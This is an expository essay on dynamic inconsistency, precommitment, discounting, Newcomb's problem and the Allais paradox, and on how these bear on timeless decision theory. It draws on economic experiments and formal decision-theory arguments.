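# Precommitment and Dynamic Inconsistency as Background to Timeless Decision Theory

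## Deciding now and deciding later

People sometimes make plans that they know they will not want to carry out. Someone who wants to work before breakfast sets her alarm for six, knowing from experience that at six she will want to turn it off and sleep. So she puts the clock across the room, where she cannot silence it without getting up. In his 1978 essay *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling listed this among the little tricks people play on themselves, along with setting a watch fast or letting a friend police their cigarettes.

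Economists call the sleeper's condition *dynamic inconsistency*, or time inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent when her best plan, judged in advance, includes a step she will foreseeably judge wrong when it comes. For the sleeper, that step is getting up. Moving the clock is an instance of *precommitment*, an act that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that the agent will later choose as she now wishes. The clock only makes staying in bed less attractive, since she can still cross the room, silence it and go back to bed. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955), which brought the problem into economics, describes both forms of precommitment. A person may bind his future conduct irrevocably, or arrange a penalty for his future self if he misbehaves.

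Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adopted both ideas in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) to begin his argument that the standard theories of rational choice are flawed. The argument centers on a puzzle about two boxes and a predictor. Following it requires a way to score options and a way to diagram successive choices.

### Expected utility and the decision tree

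Decision theory scores outcomes by their *utility*, a number for how much the agent wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how such numbers can be derived. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Now imagine a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If a 3/4 chance of Cardiff would make you indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

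The sum in that example is an *expected utility*, the total of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. On the orthodox view, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Theorists represent a series of choices with a *decision tree*, a diagram in which each choice point has a branch for every option open to the agent there. Some branches end in outcomes and others lead to further choice points, often after the agent has learned something. A *plan* specifies what the agent does at each choice point she might reach. Theorists also call a plan a *policy* when it is a rule that maps observations to acts.

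The stock example is Ulysses, who must sail past an island where the Sirens sing. His tree has two steps. At the first he either has his crew tie him to the mast, in which case he gets home with some humiliation and makes no further choice, or he sails unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained he reaches a second choice point, within earshot of the song, where he can hold his course for Ithaca or stay on the island for good. Before setting out he would most like to hear the song and sail freely home. Say he gives that outcome a utility of 10, getting home tied up an 8, and life on the island a 0. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

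*Backward induction* solves such a tree from its far end. One works out what the agent will choose at the last choice point, replaces that point with the resulting outcome, and then moves back a step. At the island Ulysses will want to stay, because the song will have changed what he wants. "Sail unrestrained" therefore leads to the island, which he now values at 0, so being tied to the mast, which he values at 8, is the better option. The calculation uses his later preferences to predict what he will do at the island and his present ones to evaluate the outcome.

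If he is unsure of himself, he can compare his options by expected utility. Suppose he would hold his course with probability q. Sailing unrestrained is worth 10q, which is better than being tied to the mast only if q is above 0.8. In the encyclopedia's version, he is certain to give in, so q is zero.

The plan with the highest score is to sail unrestrained and keep going, but he would abandon it halfway. He therefore chooses the mast, giving up two points to precommit. The literature calls someone who reasons backward in this way a sophisticated chooser. A naive chooser ignores that he may drop his plan, and a resolute chooser keeps to his plan because he adopted it.

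### New evidence, new tastes and abandoned plans

An agent can change course without being inconsistent. Suppose a walker plans to take the coast path unless the morning forecast warns of a storm, in which case she will go inland. If the forecast warns of a storm and she goes inland, she has changed her mind about where to walk but has still followed her plan. Responding to evidence in this way is usually beneficial. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs in the standard way will always want free evidence that may bear on her decision.

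Strotz excluded this harmless case from his problem. He left out risk and uncertainty and imagined a person dividing a fixed stock of consumption over time, free to reconsider as he went along. Strotz asked whether that person would keep to his original plan if everything he had expected about his desires and his means turned out to be true. He concluded that in general the person would not, and that new evidence could not explain the change.

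In Strotz's case, the explanation is a *preference reversal*, a change over time in which of two fixed outcomes or gambles an agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who wants a decent retirement. In advance, she prefers saving part of next year's pay to spending it on a trivial indulgence. As each chance to save approaches, she comes to prefer the indulgence and spends the money, always intending to spend less afterwards. Only her ranking of the two outcomes changes. She might precommit by joining a scheme at work that starts in a month, pays part of her wages into a fund, charges a heavy penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Or, if she hates to break a promise, she could promise a friend that she will save.

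Preference reversal and dynamic inconsistency are distinct, and either can occur without the other. Ulysses undergoes a strong preference reversal at the mast, but his ship still sails home because his plan requires no further action from him. An agent can also foresee abandoning a plan even though her tastes never change.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the best-known example of this in 1983. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You do not have to drink it to be paid. By the afternoon you either have the money or you do not, and drinking the toxin would only make you ill for a day.

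Most people would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars, but would rather not be ill for nothing. Both preferences hold at midnight and the next afternoon. The best result would be to take the money and leave the vial alone, but nobody can achieve this by planning it, since a person who plans not to drink does not intend to drink. The best available plan is to intend to drink and then do so. Yet you can foresee that you will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes, and if you are confident that you will not drink, you probably cannot form the intention. Kavka also ruled out precommitment, since the billionaire's terms forbid outside incentives and hypnotists.

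We can criticize the retirement saver's preferences for giving too much weight to the near future, but that criticism doesn't apply to the person facing the vial. Her trouble comes from a reward that depends on what she is going to do and arrives before she does it. Newcomb's problem has the same structure.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*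 (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor's past forecasts have been right 99% of the time.

| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two rules of choice give opposite answers. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. In calculating expected utility, an evidential agent uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, just as she would if someone told her what she had done and asked her to guess the rest. Letting dollars stand for utility:

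- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, which scores far higher than taking both. With these prizes, one-boxing would still score higher with a much less accurate predictor, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. A causal agent imagines setting her own act, lets its effects change, and holds everything else fixed. Her choice does not affect the contents of the closed box, so she uses the same probability p that it is full for both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this, and she usually leaves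 with $1,000.

Her reasoning relies on *dominance*, the principle that one should prefer an act that turns out better than another in every possible state of the world. Everyone agrees that dominance fails when the act influences the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying changes his chance of passing. The two camps disagree about whether dominance applies when an act is evidence about the state but doesn't influence it, as with the choice of boxes in Newcomb's problem.

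The evidential agent does well in Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky also describes a problem in which the evidential rule looks foolish. In it, a gene makes people likely to die of throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death whether or not someone has the gene. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, against 99% of those who don't, and among people without the gene the figures are 8% and 11%. But chewing is also evidence of having the gene, so an agent who follows the evidential rule will refuse the gum and lose its protection. Causal theorists regard one-boxing as the same error, and say it wins money only because the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality.

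A causal agent's opinion of one-boxing depends on when she is asked. Suppose she hears about the game before the predictor has studied her, and she can make a resolution that she cannot revise. Resolving to take one box would then cause the predictor to fill it, so by her own rule she should make the resolution at once. Once the boxes are in place, she would like to be free of the resolution and take both, although her taste for money has not changed. Some causal theorists accept this result and hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box although one-boxing itself is irrational. Yudkowsky thinks the result counts against the causal rule.

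Yudkowsky instead proposes *timeless decision theory* (TDT), the rule that an agent should choose as if it determined the output of the abstract computation its decision implements, wherever that computation runs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who models the agent accurately is in effect running the same computation, so a TDT agent takes one box. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene does not model the agent, so a TDT agent chews the gum. Yudkowsky also argues that evidential and causal agents able to modify themselves would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems.

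Chapters 11 and 12 of the paper set out the theory. In Chapter 12, "Precommitment and Dynamic Consistency", Yudkowsky cites Strotz, retells the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to a mast, and asks whether an agent who would pay to bind herself before the predictor arrives is in the same position.

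## Plans undone by impatience

The worker who keeps postponing her retirement saving *discounts* the future, meaning that she gives a satisfaction less weight the further off it is. Strotz noticed that the weight people give a future date can depend on the date itself as well as on how far off it is. He imagined having champagne on September 26, his birthday. If he cares about the date only because it is his birthday, the champagne matters as much to him in June as in the last week of September. If he also cares how far off it is, the champagne will probably matter more as the day gets closer.

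Strotz's problem arises from discounting by distance in time. His agent scores a plan for using up his stock by adding up the utility of consumption at each date, weighted according to how far away the date is. When he reconsiders the plan later, he uses the same weights, but every date is closer, so each gets the weight a nearer date had before.

Suppose someone has $110 to spend over three weeks and gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to this week, next week and the week after. Suppose also that doubling a week's spending always adds the same amount of utility (economists call this logarithmic utility). Her best plan is to divide the money in proportion to the weights, spending $60, $30 and $20. A week later she has $50 left and two weeks to go, with weights of 1 and 1/2. She now wants to spend $33.33 in the second week instead of $30, which leaves $16.67 for the third. Her plan has changed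 even though nothing unexpected happened, because she now gives the second week twice the weight of the third, up from one and a half times.

### Why exponential discounting is the exception

She would have kept to her plan if the relative weight of the last two weeks had stayed the same. The weight on a date D weeks away is λ(D), with λ(0) = 1. In a week, the dates now one and two weeks away will be zero and one week away, so she will divide money between them as planned only if λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0). If this ratio is k, the same argument for the next pair of weeks gives λ(3)/λ(2) = k, and so on. Each weight is therefore k times the one before, so λ(D) = k^D. This is *exponential discounting*, and Strotz proved that it is the only way of discounting by distance that guarantees the agent will confirm her first plan whenever she reconsiders it.

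For example, if k = 1/2 and she has $70, she plans to spend $40, $20 and $10. A week later she divides the remaining $30 into $20 and $10, as planned, so she is consistent despite being very impatient.

Weighting outcomes by calendar date does not make an agent inconsistent, because the dates stay the same as time passes. Tyson (2006), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the exact condition for consistency. The weight that an agent at date t puts on a later date s must equal σ(s)/σ(t), where σ is some function of the date alone. When she compares two future dates, σ(t) cancels out, so today's date makes no difference. For example, she can care ten times as much about her birthday as about any other day and still follow her plan.

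### A preference reversal in numbers

Strotz suspected that most people are born with weights that favor the near future more than exponential discounting allows. Psychologists later found this pattern in experiments with people and animals, as Shefrin (2025) recounts in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*. The weights drop steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. This is called *hyperbolic discounting*, and in one simple formula for it, a reward of A dollars due in D days is worth A/(1 + D) now.

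Suppose an agent must choose on day 10 between $60 immediately and $100 on day 12. The table shows what each reward is worth to her on different days, first under the hyperbolic formula and then under exponential discounting with a daily factor of 0.8.

| Day of comparison | $60, hyperbolic | $100, hyperbolic | $60, exponential | $100, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.45 | 7.69 | 6.44 | 6.87 |
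| 8 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 38.40 | 40.96 |
| 9 | 30.00 | 25.00 | 48.00 | 51.20 |
| 10 | 60.00 | 33.33 | 60.00 | 64.00 |

The hyperbolic agent prefers the $100 before day 8, is indifferent on day 8, and prefers the $60 after that. On day 0, the extra two days' wait for the $100 raises the number she divides by only slightly, from 11 to 13, but on day 10 it triples that number, from 1 to 3.

For the exponential agent, waiting two more days always multiplies a reward's value by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The $100 is therefore worth 64/60 times as much as the $60 on every day up to the choice, so she never changes her mind. With a daily factor of 0.7, she would prefer the $60 throughout.

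Economists mostly use a simpler approximation, *quasi-hyperbolic* or beta-delta discounting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson applied to saving in the 1990s. The present has a weight of 1, and a date D periods away has a weight of β × δ^D. Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. Economists call this reduction *present bias*. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the agent in the example prefers the $100 on every day up to day 9. On day 10 the $60 is immediate, so β does not apply to it, while the $100 is worth 100 × 0.7 × 0.81 = 56.7 to her. She therefore takes the $60.

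Researchers have used the beta-delta form to study delays in getting mammograms, choices about welfare benefits, and demand for insecticide-treated bed nets. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that researchers can often learn little about β alone from the data in such studies. They precisely estimated the product βδ, which an agent uses to weigh the present against the next period, but their separate estimates of β and δ were poor. They recommend looking for preference reversals directly, as experimenters do.

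### Precommitment and consistent planning

An agent who knows she will take the $60 can try to bind herself in advance, but she needs a commitment that her later self can't undo. Strotz opened his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his crew to tighten his ropes if he begs them to let him go. Strotz's everyday examples included Christmas Clubs, savings schemes that held people to a schedule of deposits and limited withdrawals. They paid so little interest that they were hard to justify as investments. He also had his own academic salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest.

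In the example, she would pay up to $2.24 on day 0 for such a commitment, because the $100 is then worth $7.69 to her and the $60 she will otherwise take is worth $5.45. If she could pay out of the $100 when it arrived, she would give up as much as $29.09 of it, because the remaining $70.91 would also be worth $5.45 to her on day 0. But on day 9 she would refuse the commitment even if it were free, and on day 10 she would pay up to $26.67 to escape from it.

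It isn't obvious that the day-0 judgment should prevail. Strotz thought the question had no clear answer, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" whose interests conflict. In practice, he suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as none of the dates involved is close.

Strotz also argued that uncertainty keeps people from precommitting more often. Someone who may need cash on day 10 has a reason to keep the $60 available. People even pay for options, which widen their later choices instead of restricting them.

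When precommitment is unavailable or not worthwhile, Strotz recommended *consistent planning*, his name for the sophisticated chooser's backward reasoning. Suppose someone offers the agent $6 on day 0 to give up the later choice. If she expects to wait for the $100, she will turn the offer down, because the $100 is worth 7.69 to her on day 0. A consistent planner foresees that she will take the $60 instead, which is worth only 5.45 to her on day 0, so she accepts the $6.

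Strotz was wrong about how a consistent planner divides a stock over time. He thought she would behave as if she discounted exponentially, at the rate at which her true weights were falling at that moment. Pollak showed in 1968 that she must take account of the whole future path of her weights. His counterexample used logarithmic utility, as in the $110 example. With this utility, a consistent planner spends the same amounts as someone who doesn't foresee her own overspending, here $60, $33.33 and $16.67. The consistent planner knows in the first week that she will overspend in the second, but this gives her no reason to change what she spends in the first.

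Theorists now treat consistent planning as a game between a person's successive selves. A plan is an equilibrium if no self would gain by departing from it, given what the later selves will do. Shefrin proves that under hyperbolic discounting such a plan is inefficient, meaning that there is another plan every self would prefer. The person can't carry out that plan without a way to bind herself. Shefrin also doubts that people reason like players in this game. He argues that the evidence better fits a conflict between two mental systems operating at once, one deliberate and the other fast and automatic.

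The mathematical theory now covers much more than impatience. In *Here, there and everywhere*, Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026) compare precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents, and discuss other sources of inconsistency besides discounting. An investor can also abandon her plan because she wants a high average return with little variance, or because her tolerance for risk changes with her wealth. The paper focuses on agents who judge outcomes against a reference point that moves with their situation, and shows that non-exponential discounting is a special case in which the reference point is the current time.

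### Evidence that people reverse

Most early experiments asked people to choose between sums of money at different dates. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines, asking hypothetical questions such as whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month. Some minutes later they asked about the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5% were more patient about the distant choice than the near one, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But 19.8% were less patient about the distant choice, which the researchers attributed mostly to noise. If noise is equally likely to shift answers in either direction, it could also account for most of the 27.5%.

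Money is also an awkward way to test for impatience, because a person who takes $60 today need not spend it today, and someone who doubts that the experimenter will pay up later has a good reason to take the early payment. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) avoided both problems by having people schedule work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week study with a $100 bonus for finishing. The jobs were transcribing blurry Greek letters and playing Tetris, and participants divided the tasks between two dates a week apart. They made this choice a week before the first date and again on that date, knowing that one of their decisions would count. On average, they assigned about 9% more work to the first date when choosing a week ahead than when choosing on the day. In a companion experiment with cash, the same people showed almost no present bias.

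*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) supports the contrast. It pools 86 studies and estimates β at 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.750 for other rewards.

Even the effort experiments may understate the bias, because participants usually make many choices knowing that only one will count. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) had workers divide 360 rows of tedious counting between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after, choosing first on the Monday before and again on the first workday. When each choice had a 10% chance of counting, the estimate of β was 0.895. It fell to 0.281 when workers knew on the first workday that the choice they were making would set their workload. That estimate is far below the pooled figure and comes from one experiment, so it needs repeating. Still, a drop makes sense if people are most tempted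 by what they are certain to get at once.

### Who takes up commitment devices

Ashraf and colleagues then tested whether people would bind themselves. They offered 710 of the surveyed clients an account that locked savings until a date or amount the client chose, except in emergencies such as illness. Although the account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, 202 people (28.4%) opened it. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8.

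Women whose survey answers had reversed toward the present were more likely to open the account, as one would expect if they were protecting themselves from their later choices. The link was weaker for men and not statistically significant. Similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who would open one, although ice cream ought to be a better test of temptation than money.

In the Berkeley study, 59% of participants chose to give their earlier schedule a 90% chance of counting when this was free, and they tended to be the people who had shown present bias. But demand disappeared once participants had to pay. The agent in the worked example, by contrast, would pay $2.24 to secure a prize worth 7.69 to her.

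*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) casts serious doubt on what the take-up of commitment contracts reveals. The researchers offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer has no financial upside, so it should appeal only to someone who wants to push herself to go. The share who took it was 64% for a threshold of 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Then the researchers offered $80 on condition that members visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts, and about half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less.

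Someone trying to control herself has no reason to want both a contract to go to the gym more and a contract to go less. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth. They also show that few people should want such contracts if they are even moderately uncertain about the future, which agrees with Strotz's explanation of why precommitment is uncommon. If nearly everyone should refuse, mistakes will mostly add takers, so high take-up can be a sign of confusion.

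The gym members had self-control problems. The researchers estimated their average β at 0.55, while the members' forecasts implied that they believed it was 0.84. But neither measure was closely related to who took a contract. Telling members how often they had come in the past, and that people at the gym tended to overestimate their future visits, made them less likely to commit. This may have been sensible, since someone who will probably miss the target should keep the certain $80. The researchers estimated that people who took the contracts for more visits lost between $8 and $19 each on average, even after counting the benefits of the extra exercise and giving the present no special weight.

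Experience may explain part of the difference between the studies. Participants at Berkeley had done the tasks for weeks before anyone offered them a commitment. Carrera and colleagues also cite a study of data-entry workers in which take-up of commitment contracts matched signs of time inconsistency only after the workers had encountered the contracts repeatedly.

People who want to bind themselves can still choose a commitment that is too weak. John's *When Commitment Fails* reports another Philippine experiment, with 913 people, in which savers designed their own installment plans and set their own penalties for stopping. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low. In the worked example, a penalty for taking the $60 has to exceed $26.67 to make the agent wait on day 10. If she sets it at $20,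 she will take the $60 anyway and keep $40, which is worth 3.64 to her on day 0, compared with 5.45 if there were no penalty.

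## Plans undone by attitudes to risk

An agent who discounts exponentially, or doesn't discount at all, can still abandon a plan because of the way she weighs risks. The French economist Maurice Allais described the pattern of choices responsible in 1953. Yudkowsky presents it with four gambles:

- A: a 33/34 chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing
- B: $2,400 for certain
- C: a 33/100 chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing
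- D: a 34/100 chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing

Many people prefer B to A but C to D, which is known as the *Allais paradox*. Each preference seems reasonable on its own. A pays slightly more on average ($2,426), but B removes any risk of winning nothing. With C or D the player will probably win nothing anyway, and a prize that is $100 bigger seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning. Yet C is the same as a 34/100 chance of playing A, because 34/100 × 33/34 = 33/100, and D is the same as a 34/100 chance of getting B.

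### The independence axiom

Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. Let u be the player's utility for money, with u($0) = 0. If she prefers B to A, then

u($2,400) > 33/34 × u($2,500).

Multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives

34/100 × u($2,400) > 33/100 × u($2,500),

so she prefers D to C. The proof works for any u. We therefore can't explain the Allais choices by supposing that an extra $100 means little to someone who already has $2,400.

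The choices violate the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers lottery B to lottery A should also prefer a probability p of B to the same probability p of A when the remaining probability, 1 − p, goes to the same third lottery Q in both cases. This holds for every Q and every p above zero. In the Allais paradox, p is 34/100 and Q is a certainty of getting nothing.

Independence is one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in the 1940s. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, states the result for an agent who can rank all lotteries and whose ranking is transitive and has no sudden jumps as probabilities change. She ranks lotteries by expected utility if and only if she obeys independence.

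Evidential and causal agents both maximize expected utility, so neither makes the Allais choices. If a causal agent changes her mind in Newcomb's problem, her attitude to risk is not the reason.

### The switch and the two pennies

Yudkowsky uses a game to show how the Allais choices can cost a player money. At noon an operator rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05 the operator looks at a switch. If the switch is at Y, he pays her $2,400. If the switch is at X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $2,500 unless the die shows 34.

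The switch starts at Y. Before noon, leaving it there gives her gamble D, and moving it to X gives her gamble C. She prefers C, so she pays the operator a penny to move it. Suppose the die then shows 20. She now gets A if the switch stays at X and B if it goes back to Y. She prefers B, so she pays another penny to move it back, which leaves the switch where it started and her two cents poorer.

Her preferences among the four gambles are the same at 11:55 and at 12:03, but the die roll has changed which gambles the switch controls.

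She pays a penny before noon in every game, and a second penny to move the switch back only if the die shows 34 or less. That happens in 34 games out of 100, so she loses 1.34 cents per game on average. In the other 66 games the first penny buys her nothing, because she would have received nothing with the switch in either position. She would have done better to leave the switch alone whatever the die showed.

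A *money pump* is a series of trades like this, each of which the agent willingly accepts, that leaves her where she started but with less money. The operator doesn't make a profit from this one, since he pays out $816 per game on average. But he would have paid that without the trades, and with them he collects the pennies.

The amounts can be much larger than a penny. Suppose the player values each gamble at its prize multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of winning. (The weights here are only for illustration.)

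| Gamble | Chance of winning | Weight | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33/34 | 0.9 | $2,250 |
| B | 1 | 1 | $2,400 |
| C | 33/100 | 0.3 | $750 |
| D | 34/100 | 0.305 | $732 |

Reducing a probability from 1 to 33/34 lowers its weight by a tenth, while reducing it from 34/100 to 33/100 hardly changes its weight. Before noon she would pay up to $18 to move the switch to X. If the die then shows 34 or less, she would pay up to $150 to move it back.

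She would also be better off, by her own earlier standards, if she couldn't see the die. If the operator hid the result until after 12:05, she would keep comparing C with D and leave the switch at X. Good's theorem rules out this aversion to free information for anyone who maximizes expected utility. Etchart-Vincent lists it among the problems economists have raised with preferences that violate independence.

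### What looking ahead can and cannot save

A sophisticated chooser foresees that if the game continues past noon, she will want B and will pay to put the switch back. Moving it to X before noon would gain her nothing, so she refuses and keeps her pennies.

She still ends up with D instead of C, the gamble she prefers, although C was available to anyone who could be relied on to leave the switch at X. With the weights in the table, she would pay up to $18 before noon for a lock that held the switch at X. Like the agent who locked in her $100 prize, she would later pay to escape this precommitment. At 12:03 she would give up to $150 to have the lock removed.

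Losing the two pennies is therefore weaker evidence against the Allais choices than it first appears. It shows that a naive chooser can lose money by making these choices when she faces an operator who knows her preferences. To show that the choices are irrational for everyone, a critic needs an objection other than the lost money.

### From consistent plans to expected utility

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made such an objection in 1968, which Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins the player a prize that she knows in advance. A white ball lets her choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 she announces what she will choose if she draws a white ball. She draws at 9:00 and, if the ball is white, chooses at 9:05.

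Raiffa asked whether her choice at 9:05 should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether her announcement should differ from her choice. If both answers are no, the prize for orange should not affect her announcement either. But most people say they want the certain $1 million for white if orange also pays $1 million, and prefer to try for the $5 million if orange pays nothing. These are Allais's original choices, in a form that separates the draw from the decision.

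The full argument has three premises:

- *Reduction*: the agent cares about the overall probability of each outcome, and not about how many draws or rolls produce it.
- *Agreement of plan and tree*: as she moves through the decision tree, she does what she would have chosen if she had been able to fix her whole plan at the start.
- *Separability*: at each choice point, she chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history.

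Suppose a player would choose B over A if simply offered the two. Separability implies that she will want the switch at Y after the die shows 34 or less. The agreement of plan and tree implies that she must also want it at Y when she plans before noon. Reduction makes planning on Y equivalent to choosing D, and planning on X equivalent to choosing C, so she must prefer D to C. The same steps work for any pair of lotteries and any probability of reaching the choice, which gives the independence axiom.

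Etchart-Vincent also gives the converse. For an agent who ranks all lotteries transitively and continuously and satisfies reduction and separability, plans and actions will always agree if she obeys independence and can differ if she does not. The problem also arises outside contrived games with switches. Lotito cites a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that a similar result holds for bidders in ascending auctions.

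The economist Peter Hammond gave the argument its most rigorous form. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence from a principle he called consequentialism. According to this principle, the results of an agent's behavior should depend only on which consequences are available to her, and not on the structure of the tree that leads to them. He also required her to behave in any later part of a tree as she would if that part were the whole problem, which is separability. (Other writers use "consequentialism" for separability alone.)

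*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret. Hammond argues that a rational agent's behavior should be explicable in every decision tree as avoiding consequences she could have predicted she would regret. He proves that this is possible only if her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a related axiom for events without given probabilities. This condition rules out the preferences of both the naive player and the sophisticated one. The sophisticated player loses no pennies, but she can see in advance that she will end up with D when some sequence of moves would have given her C.

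One response to the argument is to change one's preferences. Hammond quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his own answers to Allais's questions violated independence and decided he had made a mistake. Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because another $93.85 seems trifling, but then realizes he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Similarly, one percentage point seems trifling when the chance of winning is only 34%. But the player loses that point only in games that continue past noon, where losing it means taking a 1/34 risk of getting nothing instead of receiving money for certain.

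### When the odds are unknown

A similar conflict arises when people don't know the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The two pairs of bets differ only in whether a blue ball pays.

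Suppose someone with these preferences will learn whether the ball is blue and, if it isn't, can then choose between red and green. She plans to choose red if blue pays nothing, and green if blue pays. But once she knows that the ball isn't blue, separability requires her to make the same choice in both cases, so she will abandon one of the plans.

Hill (2020) argues that economists have formalized dynamic consistency incorrectly, and that a better version removes the conflict. For Hill, the principle should apply to the contingencies the agent herself expects and plans for, not to a set the theorist fixes. This could excuse an investor who changes course after news she had not planned for. It is less helpful to the player with the switch, who knows before noon that she will see the die.

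### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability, the assumption that once the die has shown 20, the player should ignore the 66% chance she ran of getting nothing. Machina argues that although she has already borne this risk, it can still matter to what she should do next. An agent who obeys independence can safely ignore past risks, because they make no difference to how she ranks the remaining options. But an agent who cares about the whole gamble would in effect be replacing her preferences with different ones if she ignored them.

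Machina's agent therefore keeps the 66% chance in her calculation. At 12:03 she is still comparing C with D, which are worth $750 and $732 to her, so she leaves the switch at X. She pays one penny before noon, gets the gamble she wanted, and refuses to pay another. She makes the Allais choices without abandoning her plan or being exploited by the money pump. Lotito treats her as essentially the same as the resolute chooser, whom the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed as an answer to the problem.

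A player could instead reject reduction. She might prefer C to D when each is a single draw but prefer a 34/100 chance of B to a 34/100 chance of A when there are two rolls. She would then leave the switch at Y throughout and pay nothing. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate reduction, but that a plan's value is difficult to calculate without it.

Machina's reply doesn't refute Hammond's proof that nobody can make the Allais choices and satisfy all of its premises. But the proof doesn't establish that a rational agent must accept separability. Neither does the money pump, since Machina's agent avoids it by rejecting separability. The dispute is about whether a risk that didn't materialize can be a reason for choosing one option over another.

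Fairness seems to make past chances relevant to a present choice. In a standard example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she thinks tossing a coin is better than picking one. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is no better than either. Suppose the coin favors her daughter. If the mother ignored past tosses, she would always have the same reason to toss again and would never hand over the treat. It seems more sensible to give it to her daughter, because her son has had his chance.

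Defenders of independence can answer that a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given without one, so the mother doesn't violate the axiom. But the Allais player can use the same defense. She can say that getting nothing after passing up a guaranteed $2,400 is worse than getting nothing in a game she would probably have lost anyway. If every such distinction makes the outcomes different, almost any pattern of choice satisfies independence.

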